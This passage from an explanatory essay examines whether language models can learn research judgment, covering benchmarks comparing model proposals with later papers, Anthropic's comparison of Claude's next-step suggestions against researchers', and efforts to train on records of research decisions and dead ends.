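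A proposed experiment can be sensible and still be scored as a miss because it doesn't match a hidden experiment. For example, GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the recipes, so that the fish ones were safe and the others poisonous, to test whether the effect depended on fish in particular.

Readers also questioned a claim that two models had memorised *Alignment Pretraining*. One reader pointed out that Claude Haiku 4.5 came out before the paper. The study's author accepted that the memorisation check had been poor, and both the author and that reader thought memorisation didn't explain the results.

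Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *IdeaTaste*. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected over 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers published in the same areas in 2026. Their baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The models' proposals reached about 26% of this baseline for cited literature and 18% for ideas. The models often identified the problems that researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches.

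The baseline favours people somewhat, because researchers publishing in 2026 could learn about developments that year and the models could not. Several of the models were also small and cheap. But experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which found that the models' proposals came closest to the published papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, which fits the 2023 experiment. Proposals unlike any 2026 paper did worst, so in the experts' view they weren't good ideas that the field had overlooked.

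### When a real session went wrong

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a test the company ran on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

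Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic sees this as an early sign that models are getting better at the judgment calls research depends on. It also says the comparison isn't like-for-like, because it chose moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

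If these two rates, 64% and 20%, applied to all of a researcher's decisions, more than two-thirds of those decisions would have to be detours for the model to win half the time. Most researchers presumably do better than that, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. It does suggest that a second opinion from a model could help researchers when they are going wrong, if they can tell that they are.

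The judge could see where the researcher's choice led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so its flaws could not show. A Claude judge may also prefer Claude's phrasing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) warns that judges who see only the text of an idea reward unchecked claims and penalise cited ones.

Models do better when they can test their ideas against a score. In other work by Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce measurable failures such as deception, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Like the students adjusting their wheels, an agent that can try many methods and measure each one has less need to know in advance which ones are promising.

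### Training on records of research

If papers leave out most of the judgment, training on records of the research process might help. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, looked for such records in the saved histories of researchers' code. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and found a sufficiently detailed history for only 4% of them. A language model extracted 13,271 decisions about methods and experiments from these histories. Researchers later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of them, which readers of the papers might never have known.

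Gong and colleagues report that training on these sequences helped models with new research decisions. They also used a model to look for patterns that recur across projects. One pattern, which people could also use, was to build a small, manageable problem when a result has several possible causes, to separate them.

But code histories have similar gaps to laboratory notebooks. An option that someone considered for a week but never programmed doesn't appear in them. The collection also includes only projects that ended in a NeurIPS paper. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) notes that notebooks and code histories often omit the alternatives or contain justifications written after the fact.

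*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) addressed the shortage of records by generating them. One model started from a finished paper or proposal and wrote a plausible account of the research that might have led to it, including weak ideas the imagined researcher rejected. Another model checked that the account sounded natural and didn't give away the outcome. This produced 1,170 records. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, these accounts may be plausible without being true.

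*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recommends recording each change to an idea, with the evidence and reason for it, and keeping failed ideas. The BC Protocol is another attempt to collect reasons that finished writing leaves out. *TIGER* (2026) tries to learn individual researchers' taste so that a model can suggest ideas tailored to them.

### What this can tell us about people

If a model succeeds at one of these tasks, the text may contain enough information to learn some of the relevant judgment. But the model may have needed millions of documents, so a student can't expect the same from a reading list. A person might still succeed where a model fails, because people can ask the researcher questions, run their own experiments, or recognise a situation from their own work.

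The damaged traces suggest an experiment with people. Researchers could take several projects with good process records and prepare two equally long and clear accounts of each, one with the dead ends and one without. Two groups of newcomers would each study one version, then try to find faults in new projects. If the group that saw the dead ends did better, that would be evidence that people, like the model, learn something from mistakes and corrections that they don't learn from a finished solution.
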